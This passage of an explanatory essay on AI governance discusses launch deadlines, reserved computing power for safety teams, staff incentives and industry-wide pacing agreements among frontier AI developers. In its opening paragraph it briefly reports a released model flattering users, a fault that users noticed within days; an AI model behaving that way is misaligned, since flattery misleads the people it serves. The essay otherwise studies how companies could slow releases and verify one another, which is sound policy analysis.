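Gradual release can also reveal faults that no test would. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue for building a society that can withstand AI's failures. They compare this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belt laws. The argument is good for problems such as flattery, which users noticed within days, but much weaker for faults that users can't see or that cause irreversible harm. It also doesn't excuse the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, with experimental models that the public wasn't using.

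Companies do not always put commercial interests first. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused valuable training, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A serious incident can also damage a company's sales, which gives managers a selfish reason to avoid one. This reason is strongest for harms that customers would hear about and blame on the company.

### Remedies inside a company

A developer could wait to announce a launch date until reviewers have approved the model. Nobody outside the company would then be expecting the model on a particular date, so a week's delay during review would do little harm to the company's reputation. Product teams would object that customers and advertisers need notice, but the company could give them a range of several months for the launch, or start marketing later.

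Removing a deadline doesn't fix the underlying safety problem. After *Columbia*, NASA spent more than two years preparing to fly again and delayed the launch when the work took longer than expected. The next shuttle, launched in July 2005, still shed a large piece of foam, although the foam didn't hit the shuttle. NASA did not fly again for almost another year.

Reserving time and computing power would prevent the slow losses of the capability trap. In the illustration above, hiring about 27% more testers would have provided the same 38 tests a week without cutting upkeep. Repenning and Sterman found that in successful programmes, leaders explicitly put the time saved by better methods into further improvement. An AI developer might likewise use the days it saves through automated testing to have people look for problems the tests can't detect.

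When a developer reserves computing power for safety teams, somebody also needs to be able to check the amount. In 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year. Fortune reported, from anonymous sources, that the team never got its share. A quarterly statement to the board's safety committee of how much computing power safety teams requested and received would have shown whether that was true.

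Bonuses that depend on a launch give reviewers and engineers a reason to overlook bad news. Ending them is sensible but won't be enough where staff own shares, because a successful launch can make those more valuable too. Promotions matter too. Repenning and Sterman describe companies that promoted people who rescued troubled projects and ignored those who had prevented the trouble. A developer could count a delay in an employee's favour at the next promotion round if somebody outside the launch team judges that it was justified.

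### Coordinated pacing

None of these measures would stop a competitor from going faster. In July 2026, employees therefore called for coordinated pacing across the industry in a letter, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The aim is to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Amodei proposed evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, the easiest of the three because they don't require the company to slow down.

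*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which starts from Amodei's proposal, gives a reason for acting early. In its model, two firms risk disaster whenever their technology is ahead of safety. Both pause when they are level with each other and only slightly ahead of safety, but both race when they are far ahead of it. The model assumes that each further step adds no more risk than the one before, so firms already in great danger have less to gain by stopping. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely but doesn't guarantee it, even when safety can advance almost as quickly as the technology.

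*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on other people, and the contest to be first. An agreement on pace mainly addresses the contest. Making developers pay for the damage they cause, as California is trying to do, addresses some of the harm to others. Neither does much about impatience, which is likely to be strong in companies that need to raise money.

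A pacing agreement would have practical problems too. Competitors who agree to slow their products may break antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission. Each would also want proof that the others had slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes in its review of earlier models that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model could not make or enforce an agreement. Once companies can respond to cheating, detecting it becomes valuable.

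Companies can easily hide training runs from competitors, so Amodei's evaluators could matter for pacing as well as for safety. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to confirm that a run had stopped without revealing how the model works. For an agreement to hold, the team would need the same access at every company that signed, and assessors at OpenAI don't yet have it.
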